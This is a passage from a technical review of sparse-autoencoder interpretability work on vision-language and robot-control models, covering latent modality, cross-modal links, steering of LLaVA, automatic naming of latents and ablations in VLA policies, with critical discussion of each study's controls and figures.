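Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each model they used 600,000 vectors from COCO, a dataset of photographs with human-written captions. They compared several ways of learning a dictionary and chose BatchTopK, which was easy to train and balanced sparsity and reconstruction slightly better than the other SAEs.

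Papadimitriou and colleagues gave each latent a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A latent that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. A score of 1 means the latent is active only on images, and 0 means only on text. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. The researchers show the distribution as a histogram and describe "almost all" latents as single-modality, but they don't give a percentage. When they weighted each latent by its average activation, which they call its energy, the scores were even more concentrated near 0 and 1.

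Nearly all latents were active on only one modality, but their directions complicate the conclusion that the models keep images and text apart. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier by projecting image and text vectors onto it and measuring how well the result separated the two. An accuracy of 1 means that the direction is aligned with the modality gap, and 0.5 means that it carries no information about modality. Many latents, especially the most active ones, were excellent classifiers, but a substantial number were close to 0.5, most noticeably in CLIP and AIMv2.

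Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the step in which the SAE selects latents. Suppose a latent's direction is (1, 0, 0), which is neutral between photographs and captions, but its encoder weights are (1, 0, 0.5). Its value before selection is 1.0 on the parrot photograph and 0.2 on the parrot caption. If BatchTopK keeps only values above 0.5, the latent is active only on the photograph, even though both vectors contain the parrot component. Comparing the values of such latents before the cut-off would test this explanation directly.

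However, an accuracy near 0.5 does not prove that a direction has the same meaning in images and text. A direction for lens flare, for example, might be present in 1% of photographs, absent from every caption and otherwise neutral. With equal numbers of photographs and captions, it could classify at most 50.5% of them correctly, although it represents something found only in photographs. Latents can therefore look neutral just because they are rare. More convincingly, latents poorly aligned with modality still had a significant share of the total energy.

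### Linking image latents to text latents

If the dictionary has split shared features, it should contain pairs of latents with related meanings and similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for them with a bridge score. For image latent *i* and text latent *j*, it multiplies their average joint activity on matching images and captions by the similarity of their directions:

Bᵢⱼ = average(zᵢ × zⱼ) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

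A pair of latents scores highly only if both tend to be active on the same image-caption pairs and point in similar directions. The researchers often found many-to-many links. For example, a latent for pictures of surfboards was connected to a cluster of latents for related descriptions.

The dot product of the SAE's reconstructions of an image and its caption expands into a sum over all pairs of latents. The average of this sum over matching image-caption pairs equals the total of all the bridge scores. The bridge scores therefore divide CLIP's average similarity between images and their captions among the pairs of latents, to the extent that the SAE reconstructs it.

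Part of that similarity has nothing to do with meaning. Suppose one latent is active at strength 1 on 90% of images, another is active at strength 1 on 90% of captions, and the two are independent. Their average joint activity is 0.81. If a surfboard latent and a surfing latent are both active at strength 1 on the same 2% of image-caption pairs, their average joint activity is only 0.02. If the directions are equally similar, the uninformative pair of latents scores about 40 times higher. Subtracting the score for randomly matched images and captions would reduce that pair's score to zero and leave the surfing pair's almost unchanged.

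A high bridge score between latents with clearly related top images and captions is good evidence of overlap in the model, because the SAE's training did not reward such links. CLIP's training did reward agreement between images and captions, and the SAE helps locate some of that agreement. The score does not show whether CLIP relies on a particular link. It would help to remove the component shared by two linked latents and check whether surfing photographs still match surfing captions.

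The links also depend on whether retraining finds the same latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents each on the same SigLIP2 vectors from different random initializations, then matched the latents of each pair of SAEs as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 latents that accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

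The most active latents also appeared across training mixtures ranging from five images per text to five texts per image. The mixture changed how many image and text latents the SAE learned, so the proportion of image latents in a dictionary partly reflects its training data. Frequently used latents included ones for "red" and "two women". Latents for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts were coherent but rarely used, and another training run might not produce them, so a real link between a yak image latent and a yak text latent may be missing from another dictionary.

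### When a latent is active on both but means two things

Unlike CLIP, models that write text about images pass image and text positions through the same transformer blocks. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained TopK SAEs with 114,688 latents on the residual stream after layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, using image patches and text tokens together.

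To find out what each latent represented, they collected the ten image and ten text samples that activated it most. One model described the active part of each image. A language model then summarized the image descriptions and the text samples separately and judged whether the two summaries agreed. With an ordinary TopK SAE, 66% to 77% of the latents with a usable description had one for both images and text, but the two descriptions agreed for only 29% to 33% of those latents.

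Most latents active on both images and text therefore did not appear to represent the same thing in each. One latent in Liao and colleagues' modified SAE, described below, responded to pug dogs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Some latents did match convincingly, including one for dogs with their tongues out.

The high proportion of latents with two descriptions is compatible with the result for CLIP, because the two studies use different criteria. Liao and colleagues count a latent as multimodal if its strongest samples in each modality have something in common, even if it is far more active on one modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues compare average activations, so they would class a latent that was 100 times as active on images as on text as single-modality.

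The agreement rates also depend on the models that write and compare the descriptions. For one latent, the text samples mentioned Big Ben and the images showed a tall clock tower with a pointed spire. Liao and colleagues' procedure identified both, but a simpler procedure that asked a model to summarize the images directly found nothing they had in common. At layer 5, the simpler procedure gave usable descriptions for 66.4% of latents, and Liao and colleagues' gave them for 98.8%. Comparing randomly paired descriptions would show how many of the agreements come from an overly lenient comparison.

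### Adding structure on the image side

Liao and colleagues thought some of the confusion came from the images. An ordinary SAE treats each patch separately, so a latent for a park bench may also be active on scattered patches of grass. Their structured SAE first divides each image into 20 regions, grouping patches that are close together and connected by the model's attention. It then adds two penalties to the usual loss, both based on whether a latent is on or off at each patch.

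The exclusive penalty sums a latent's activity over all regions and squares the total. If one latent has an activity of 1 in each of two regions, the penalty is proportional to (1 + 1)² = 4. If a different latent has an activity of 1 in each region, it is proportional to 1² + 1² = 2, so the penalty encourages different latents for different regions. The group penalty encourages patches in the same region to share latents. For each latent, it adds the square root of the number of patches in the region that activate the latent. The penalty is 2 for one latent that is on at four patches, and 4 for four latents that are on at one patch each.

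Neither penalty applies to text or rewards agreement between a latent's image and text descriptions, so any improvement in that agreement is a side effect. The table compares the ordinary SAE with the structured one. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all described latents whose image and text descriptions agree.

| Layer | Described in both modalities | Agreeing, among those | Agreeing, among all described latents |
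|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasize the middle column, which improves at every layer. But at layers 10, 15 and 20, the structured SAE has fewer latents with matching descriptions than the ordinary one. At layer 10, the share of latents with matching descriptions fell by 30%, but the rate of agreement rose because the share with conflicting descriptions fell by 41%. The share of image-only latents rose from 18.5% to 50.2%. The structured SAE is better if the goal is to trust a given multimodal latent, but except at layer 5 it is worse for finding as many shared concepts as possible.

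Monosemanticity scores show a similar pattern. For latents described in both modalities, the scores rose at all four layers on both images and text; at layer 5, the text score rose from 0.872 to 0.896. For image-only latents, the score fell at layers 10, 15 and 20. This could be because some of the less coherent latents moved from the first group to the second. Liao and colleagues also infer from the lower image scores, around 0.5, that images are harder for SAEs than text. That comparison is unreliable because SigLIP2, the similarity model they used, may place any two texts closer together than any two images.

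The structured SAE succeeded in other ways. It explained over 99% of the variance with between 180 and 215 latents per input instead of 256. At layer 15, the overlap between a latent's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The training penalties used the same method of dividing images into regions, so the higher overlap mainly confirms that the training did what it was designed to do.

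### Agreement built into the training

A more direct approach is to train latents to respond to images and text in the same way. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this to connect the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna-7B, which were not trained together. Both models' weights stay fixed. A trainable network converts DINOv2's image features into a form Vicuna can use, and an encoder with 16,384 latents processes the original image features, the converted features and the text.

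Two losses align the adapted image features with the text. The first brings the overall vectors of matching images and captions together, much as CLIP's training does. The second computes the correlation *C* between each latent's values on images and every latent's values on the matching captions. It penalizes (1 − *C*)² when the two latents are the same and *C*² when they are different, which encourages each latent's image values to correlate with its own caption values and not with those of other latents. A further contrastive term rewards matching a latent's responses on images to its responses on text.

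Shen and colleagues trained the system with and without these losses. In the table, retrieval is the share of held-out images whose correct caption ranked first. CIDEr measures how closely generated captions match human-written ones, and the last column is the share of generated captions that mention an object not in the picture.

| Alignment losses | Retrieval | Same-latent correlation | CIDEr | Captions with a false object |
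|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 0.15 | 0.462 | 17.9% |
| Whole vectors | 20.5% | 0.20 | 0.485 | 15.5% |
| Individual latents | 16.8% | 0.42 | 0.478 | 16.3% |
| Both | 24.2% | 0.56 | 0.501 | 13.7% |

Each loss, used alone, most improved the measure closest to its target. The rise in correlation from 0.15 to 0.56 is therefore something the system was trained directly for, although it was measured on held-out examples, so the system did not just memorize its training pairs. The improvement in captions is more informative, because all four versions were trained to predict captions and the alignment losses improved the results further. Without those losses, the shared SAE was only slightly better than a connector with no SAE, which had a CIDEr of 0.456.

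These results support the claim that a trained network can convert DINOv2's features into a form whose latents respond somewhat as Vicuna's do to matching text. They do not show that DINOv2 and Vicuna already shared features. The bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is better evidence of sharing, though it is a single example, because its SAE was trained without images and so could not have learned to align them with text. SAVERA's design also weakens the case for shared features. It has separate decoders for images and text, so one latent stands for different directions in different spaces. An ordinary SAE must reconstruct both with a single direction, so joining unrelated features increases its reconstruction error, whereas separate decoders avoid this. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.15 without alignment is not an estimate of what an ordinary SAE would find.

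For 13 concepts, Shen and colleagues also altered four image latents, selected by their correlations with text latents, on 156 images that contained the concepts. They limited the change so that the decoded image features kept an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals. The target concept's mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by its position in a ranked list, rose by 0.27. When they shuffled the correlations before selecting latents, the mean reciprocal rank fell by 0.03. The correlations can therefore be used to find image latents that affect the named concept, at least in a system trained to have such correlations.

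The adapted image features were easier for Vicuna to use, but their visual detail was less accessible. Classifiers trained to judge spatial relations between objects scored 76.1% on the original features and 65.5% on the adapted ones, and object recognition fell from 66.6% to 59.8%. Shen and colleagues therefore added a module that combines both sets of features before Vicuna writes its answer. The module raised the CIDEr caption score from 0.501 to 0.562 and reduced the share of captions that mentioned a false object from 13.7% to 9.1%.

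## Naming visual features and changing them in LLaVA

### From an image to an answer

CLIP can match pictures with captions but cannot write captions. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. A small trained network, the projector, converts each of CLIP's patch vectors into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these converted vectors, called visual tokens, together with the user's text and writes an answer.

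Researchers can insert an SAE before the projector or inside the language model. Before the projector, the SAE handles only visual information, so changing a latent can affect the answer only through what the language model receives about the image. Inside the language model, one SAE handles both image and text positions. Changing a latent in a late layer might make the word "pencil" more likely without changing how the model represents the image.

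### Setting one latent at every patch

Pach and colleagues took the first approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They placed a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents between CLIP and the projector in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model is Vicuna. They trained this SAE on two random token vectors per ImageNet image, taken after CLIP's layer 22. Their monosemanticity scores do not describe these latents, because they computed the scores on other SAEs trained on the class token.

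To steer LLaVA, they encode the vector at every image position, replace the value of one latent with a chosen number α, and decode the result. Vicuna's weights and the user's text stay the same. If the latent had the value *a* at some patch and its direction is *d*, the decoded vector at that patch changes by

(α − a)d

Suppose a pencil latent has the value 3 on two patches and 0 on the other 574. Setting it to 100 on every patch adds 97*d* to those two and 100*d* to the rest. The intervention therefore adds nearly the same vector everywhere and erases the latent's information about where the pencil was.

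Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. Without steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the color white. They then increased the activation of a latent for which the images that activated it most showed pencils. The poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. Steering with latents for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows had a similar effect on titles for scientific articles.

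They also lowered latents to remove objects from LLaVA's descriptions. One photograph showed knives and strawberries on a cutting board, and another showed a laptop beside a holder full of pencils. As the knife latent fell below zero, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries. In the other photograph, it described the laptop as a computer monitor before leaving it out.

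Setting the knife latent to a negative value is a stronger intervention than ablation, because it subtracts the knife direction even from patches where the latent was inactive. The SAE's latents are normally zero or positive. Pach and colleagues suggest that the technique could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model. The intermediate descriptions are a problem for that use, because a filter that makes the model describe a knife as a wooden utensil replaces a true statement with a false one.

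### How far the one-word answers moved

To test more latents, Pach and colleagues set one latent at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the answer was to the 16 images that most activated that latent. They ran this test with each of the first 1,000 latents on a white image, and with each of the first ten latents on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs.

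They also treat the average similarity between a class name and a randomly chosen image (0.185) as a lower bound, and the average similarity between a class name and a representative image of that class (0.283) as an upper bound.

| | White image | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Similarity with steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Steered score divided by unsteered score | 1.22 | 1.25 |
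| Gain as a share of the range between the bounds | 48% | 53% |

On the white image, the score rises from 0.212 to 0.259. This gain of 0.047 is about half of the 0.098 range between the bounds. Pach and colleagues describe the improvement as about 22% "when considering the range" between the bounds, but 22% is the gain divided by the starting score and doesn't depend on the bounds. Comparing the gain with the range is more informative because zero is not a meaningful baseline for these scores. Even unrelated images and words average 0.185, so the 22% figure understates the improvement.

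However, the test covers only a small part of the dictionary. With Pach and colleagues' usual group sizes, the first group of this Matryoshka SAE holds 4,096 latents, including all 1,000 that were tested. Training pushes this group toward broad structure. The experiment does not show whether the narrower latents in the other 94% of the dictionary steer LLaVA equally well.

A one-word answer also cannot show what else steering damages. The white image contains nothing to misdescribe, while an answer about a photograph can move toward the steered concept only by leaving out what the photograph showed. In the pencil poem, the strongest setting made LLaVA abandon the request for a love poem. Researchers could measure this damage by asking about the rest of a photograph, or by checking whether longer answers remain fluent and follow instructions.

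The test also doesn't compare the SAE's directions with any others. Such a comparison could draw on *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a test suite for language models that covers 23 methods and baselines. One of these is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. As a control, the suite computes the same difference after dividing the examples at random. For LLaVA, the difference in means would be the average vector of pencil patches minus the average vector of other patches. If steering with it worked as well as steering with the pencil latent, the SAE's directions would be no better for steering, though the SAE would still have the advantage that nobody had to think of pencils beforehand.

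*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier result in which SAE directions outperformed the difference in means at both inserting and removing concepts. The paper's own method, VISTA, intervenes in a different place, steering the visual tokens inside the language model, and it scored higher in the paper's comparison. VISTA scored 1.43 at removing a concept, against 1.06 for an SAE of the kind Pach and colleagues trained, and 1.46 at replacing one concept with another, against 0.99 for PatchSAE. PatchSAE often led the model to mention details that were not there. The comparison may be unfair to Pach and colleagues, because the paper describes their SAE as trained on CLIP's global tokens, whereas they steered LLaVA with one trained on individual token vectors.

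It is also uncertain whether clearer latents are better for steering. Pach and colleagues recommend their monosemanticity score for choosing latents, but they did not test whether high-scoring latents steer LLaVA more effectively. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 30 SAEs trained on the text model Qwen-2.5-3B and found no significant relationship between how interpretable an SAE was and how much its latents improved steering (rank correlation −0.14, *p* = 0.28). That study compared whole SAEs rather than latents within one SAE, so it does not settle the question for LLaVA.

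### Having a larger model name the latents

Before steering with latent 39, someone has to know that it is the pencil latent. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to name latents. They trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents on layer 25 of the language model in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a later version of LLaVA. For training data, they used the conversations about images that LLaVA-NeXT's developers had trained it on. The SAE used 256 latents at each position. Doubling the size of the dictionary did not reduce the loss.

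To name a latent, the researchers averaged its activation over the 576 patches of each of 46,684 images and took the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out every patch except those where the latent was most active. LLaVA-OneVision, a 72-billion-parameter model, then described what the visible parts had in common or reported that it could not find anything.

Zhang and colleagues checked the names by having other models outline the named thing in the same five images. They compared this region with the latent's active patches using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Over a sample of 5,000 latents, the average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 on randomly chosen images. Latents named for materials averaged highest, at 0.39, and those named for colors lowest, at 0.10.

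The random comparison is too easy. With 256 of 131,072 latents active at each position, a latent is probably inactive on most random images, where the overlap is zero whatever the latent's name. A harder control would keep each latent's top images and give it another latent's name. The same five images were also used to produce and test each name, so a name that described something those images shared by chance could still score well.

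Human judgments are more reassuring. Two experts checked each of 60 names against the active regions and accepted 75% overall, ranging from 60% to 95% across six kinds of concept. GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600 names, so it appears to be more lenient than the human judges.

A good name does not show that the SAE was needed to find the feature. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human experts rated randomly selected latents and neurons from LLaVA-NeXT's language model. They found the latents only slightly more interpretable than the neurons, and both were highly interpretable throughout the model. Templeton and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The small advantage in LLaVA-NeXT makes a comparison with neurons important for any automatic naming procedure.

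### Named latents that did and did not change the answer

Zhang and colleagues steered their latents at both image and text positions. One latent was active on pictures of eating and on the written word "hungry". When they set it to 50 and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about a greedy man who would do anything for money. This would be hard to explain if the latent represented only the appearance of eating, so the example supports a link between pictures and a broader idea in text, although it covers only one latent and one story.

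In a more systematic test, they steered 100 latents named after objects while showing the model a white image and asked what it saw. The answer changed for only 11. LLaVA-1.5 must have responded much more often in the one-word test, where the average gain in CLIP similarity was 0.047. If only 11% of its latents had changed the answer, each of those would have had to raise the similarity by about 0.43, but the whole range between the bounds is only 0.098.

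The two experiments differ in model, prompt and SAE, so no single cause is certain, but the layer at which steering is applied is a plausible one. Vicuna can process a steered CLIP vector through all of its layers, whereas LLaVA-NeXT-8B has only seven of its 32 layers left after layer 25. By then the model may already have computed most of what determines its output about the image. Steering the same concept at several layers would test this.

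Zhang and colleagues also used latents to investigate a mistake. LLaVA was shown a map and asked about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin, and it answered yes although Bolivia was not on the map. To trace the answer, they estimated how setting each latent at each position to zero would change the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Testing every latent separately would take too many runs, so they multiplied the gradient of this difference by the change in each latent, which approximates the effect of every latent at once.

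The most influential image latents were active at the map's legend and country names. Of the words in the question, "Bolivia" contributed most to the answer "yes". Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLaVA had located the relevant part of the map but based its answer on prior knowledge of Bolivia.

They then looked for latents that would make the model rely more on writing in the image, and found two that changed the answer. One responded to the word "Barcelona" on street signs and the other to "Los" on traffic signs. When they raised the first, LLaVA wrote that the map did not appear to show all of Bolivia. When they raised the second, it wrote that the map did not specifically indicate whether Bolivia covered part of the basin, then began to add what "is known" about the country. Both answers are more cautious than "yes", but neither states that Bolivia is missing. One would not predict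 this effect from the label "Barcelona". A strong push along an unrelated direction might also have made the answer less confident, so raising random latents by the same amount would have been an informative control.

### Asking the model what it sees

Steering can also be used to name features. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give a vision-language model a white image, add one latent's direction to the image encoder's activations at every position, and ask the model to describe the highlighted element. Once the SAE is trained, this method needs no collection of images. They tested it on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using 8,192-latent SAEs trained on ImageNet.

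They compared the resulting names with names the same language model wrote based on each latent's top five images. They also tried a combined method that gives the model the top images while steering the latent.

Their most demanding test starts from the name alone. An image generator draws pictures from the name, and the researchers measure how strongly these activate the latent. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is then the probability that a generated picture activates the latent more than a random photograph does. A useless name should score about 0.5. In the table, the top images had green heatmaps over the active patches:

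| Encoder and depth of the SAE | Steering over a white image | Top images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, three-quarters through | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave worse names than top images at all three places, and combining the two gave the best names. One possible reason is that steering uses a latent's decoder direction, whereas its encoder weights determine which images activate it. The language model might correctly describe what the direction means to it without identifying what activates the latent.

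Ferrando and colleagues included the control that the one-word test lacked. On 1,000 latents from the middle of Gemma 3's encoder, steering with each latent's own direction scored 0.691. Random directions of the same length scored 0.439, and other latents' directions scored 0.448. The names therefore depend on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the encoder.

IoU separated real names from these controls much less clearly, averaging 0.204 for names from the correct directions and 0.149 for names from random ones. Ferrando and colleagues' figures suggest that an overlap of 0.20 could be less impressive than it looks next to a baseline of 0.005, though they are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures because the models and images were different.

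Labeling a latent from its top images can produce the wrong label, and steering can help expose the error. If a latent for branches is most active on photographs of birds in trees, a model may name it after the birds. For one such latent, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents per model on which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. Using top images with heatmaps produced animal descriptions in place of background descriptions for 125 latents in each model, or about 42% of the 300. The paper gives 47.7% for Gemma 3, which does not match its count.

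These latents were an extreme sample, so the share is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. Blacking out the inactive patches cut the number to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. Most of the problem therefore came from leaving the bird visible, and masking fixes that part without steering.

Steering can also produce false names, because the model may describe a subject that comes from neither the image nor the feature. Given a white image and no intervention, the two smaller Gemma 3 models correctly described a blank space, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, described a stylized bird in flight. The largest model still gave the best names on average under steering. Agreement between the two naming methods offers some protection against false names, since names from top images did better on the tests with generated pictures the more closely they matched the names from steering.

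### Whether a relation has a latent

Most of these names refer to objects, materials or textures, but many questions about an image depend on how its objects are arranged. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied one such question, whether a construction worker is close enough to an excavator to be struck by it.

Zhou edited photographs of building sites to make 355 pairs, in which the same worker appears near the excavator in one image and far from it in the other. When asked to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE", Qwen2.5-VL-7B called about 85% of the near scenes hazardous and 74% of the far ones. InternVL3.5-8B called every scene hazardous. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's rate fell to 11%. For Qwen, adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised the hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker into danger.

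The models might have failed to represent the distance, or represented it and given it too little weight. To find out which, Zhou trained linear classifiers and TopK SAEs on Qwen's activations at five places in the model. The SAEs learned from about 45,000 images and explained 80% to 84% of the variance. Zhou chose the best latent for each property on one set of data and tested it on another. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is again chance.

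| Property | Place in Qwen | Best single latent | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker present | Projector | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Excavator present | Image encoder, layer 27 | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Worker near or far | Language model, layer 21 | 0.548 | 0.823 |

The objects have latents that track them fairly well, though none does so as well as a classifier that can use the whole activation. The SAE may have divided workers among several latents, for example by clothing or pose. For distance, the best latent barely beat chance, even though the classifier could usually tell near from far. Zhou concludes that the relation is spread over many latents and has no identifiable feature of its own.

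The SAE could also have missed a real direction for nearness. Its dictionary had only four times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and a difference in one worker's position probably accounts for little of the variance it was trained to reproduce. A classifier trained to recover the distance from all the latents together would help show whether the information is spread across the dictionary or the SAE lost it.

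The classifier may not have found a general representation of nearness either. Its AUROC was 0.521 on unedited photographs in which human annotators had judged whether a worker was within the excavator's reach. The object classifiers still worked on these photographs, detecting a worker in 96% of them and an excavator in all of them. Qwen's activations may therefore contain a cue to distance that is specific to the edited scenes, in which one upright worker moves along the same strip of ground. An SAE trained on varied photographs would be unlikely to learn a latent for such a cue.

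The classifier's information about distance was still useful for correcting Qwen on the edited scenes. Zhou shifted the model's internal state away from "HAZARD" only when the classifier indicated that the worker was far away. This cleared 58% of the far scenes, compared with 36% when Zhou instead raised the alarm threshold until the model caught the same share of real hazards. Applying the shift to every image did about as well as raising the threshold, so the gain came from the distance information. Because the classifier fails on ordinary photographs, the correction is not ready for use on a building site.

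## Features in models that control robots

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, called the backbone, and train it on recorded demonstrations to predict what the robot did next.

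OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs each movement as seven tokens that set how the gripper moves, how it turns, and whether it is open or closed. Each token selects one of 256 possible values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate action expert, a smaller transformer that reads the backbone's internal state and outputs the next 50 movements as continuous numbers. After the robot moves, the cameras record the new scene and the model runs again, so small errors can build up.

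Researchers judge a VLA model by its success rate, the share of attempts, or rollouts, in which a real or simulated robot completes the task. Most of the SAE experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks. The effect of steering is harder to identify from a failed rollout than from LLaVA's text, where steering made the model write about pencils, because the failure shows only that the robot did not finish.

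### Matching latents to concepts

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLA models: π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers. The SAEs were TopK SAEs with *K* = 64 and four or eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

To find latents for concepts such as "open", "bowl" and "stove", they compared tasks that involve the concept with tasks that do not. For each latent they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between its average activations on the two sets of tasks divided by the standard deviation. They then multiplied *d* by the share of samples in which the latent was active, which favors latents that are active often. For example, a latent with a *d* of 2 that is active in 5% of samples scores 0.1, while one with a *d* of 0.5 that is active in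 80% scores 0.4.

Across the five models, Grant and colleagues found latents for 79 concepts. In one suite of ten tasks, π0.5's top latent for "open" perfectly separated the two tasks that involve opening something from the other eight. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a latent could match by chance. Ten tasks can be divided into those with a concept and those without in only 1,024 ways, so if 8,192 latents were each on or off at random for each task, about eight would match any given division.

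The labels could also be wrong more systematically, because each object usually appears in the same position in the training data. Grant and colleagues copied activations from π0.5's action expert during one task into rollouts of another. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the arm followed the movements of the first task. They repeated this on a physical arm after moving the first task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. Without the copied activations, it reached for the object in its new position. A latent in the action expert that is active on wine-bottle tasks could therefore represent the bottle's usual position.

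### What ablation did in five models

Before ablating latents, Grant and colleagues checked whether the robots still worked when the SAE's reconstruction replaced a layer's activations. One set of SAEs encoded each token separately, and another encoded the average over all tokens. The table gives success rates averaged over layers and suites, followed by the share of single-latent ablations that had no effect on success.

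| Model | Original activations | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens | Ablations with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 54% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 82% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 28% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 59% |

Averaging activations across tokens ruined π0.5's performance, even though the SAEs reconstructed the averaged activations with an R² above 0.95. The model's 50 action tokens represent successive movements, and a single average cannot distinguish reaching for an object from letting go of it. X-VLA did better with averaging, so no single way of training the SAE suited every model.

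To ablate a latent with value *z* and direction *d*, Grant and colleagues subtracted only its contribution, *zd*, from the activation. This kept the rest of the activation, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They tested about 15,000 concept-task pairs.

In most layers of the parts of π0.5 and GR00T that generate movements, at least 40% of ablations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. At almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% did. Grant and colleagues attribute the harmless ablations to concepts being spread over several latents, but some of the ablated latents may have had no role in producing the movement.

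SmolVLA's figures are hard to compare with the other models'. Its SAEs were applied only to what one part of each layer adds to the residual stream, so an ablation left the rest of the stream intact. This may explain why few of its ablations were catastrophic. SmolVLA also fails a third of the time without any ablation, so its success rate varies more by chance and fewer ablations would show exactly no change.

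Latents matched to concepts can matter less to a robot's success than latents that track its movements. On a LIBERO suite of pick-and-place tasks, ablating latents that Grant and colleagues had matched to concepts left π0.5's success rate at 93%, while ablating latents chosen because they tracked the arm's movements lowered it by 14 points. This comparison covered only one suite, and ablating concept latents elsewhere in the action expert often stopped the robot from succeeding at all.

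### Aligning latents with a grasp or a release

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, started with what the robot does rather than with a list of concepts. They reduced the gripper's path in each rollout to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path, which gave about four to seven key moments per rollout. They grouped similar moments within each task by camera image, gripper position and state, and time. The groups that appeared in at least half of the rollouts were kept as events, such as approaching, grasping and releasing an object. The method misses events that do not change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

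Jin and colleagues then compared each latent's activity, from five time steps before an event to five after it, with three shapes: a brief peak, a step up and a step down. They subtracted the average first, so that only changes counted. For example, a latent that stays at 8 scores 0. A latent that switches from 0 to 2 when the gripper closes scores 3.3, although its average activation is 1.1.

They compared this event-aligned ranking with two rankings by average activation, one over the time steps around events (window-mean) and one over the whole task (task-mean). They also compared it with a random group of latents that were active at least once and that none of the rankings had chosen. In OpenVLA, the two average-based rankings selected nearly the same latents, and the event-aligned ranking selected almost entirely different ones. In π0.5's action expert, the event-aligned ranking shared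 about 44% of its selections with the average-based rankings.

### Zeroing one latent at a time

Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs, also with 64 active latents, on OpenVLA and on both parts of π0.5. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never succeeded when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. CLIP had lost only about three points of accuracy in a similar test. Jin and colleagues explain that a small error can make OpenVLA choose the wrong value out of 256, and that these mistakes compound. They therefore used its last layer, 31, where the reconstruction lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 34.8%. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tested.

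To ablate a latent, they subtracted only its contribution, as Grant and colleagues had done, so reconstruction errors did not affect the results. They zeroed the top five latents from each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time and for the whole rollout. The table shows average success rates at selected layers.

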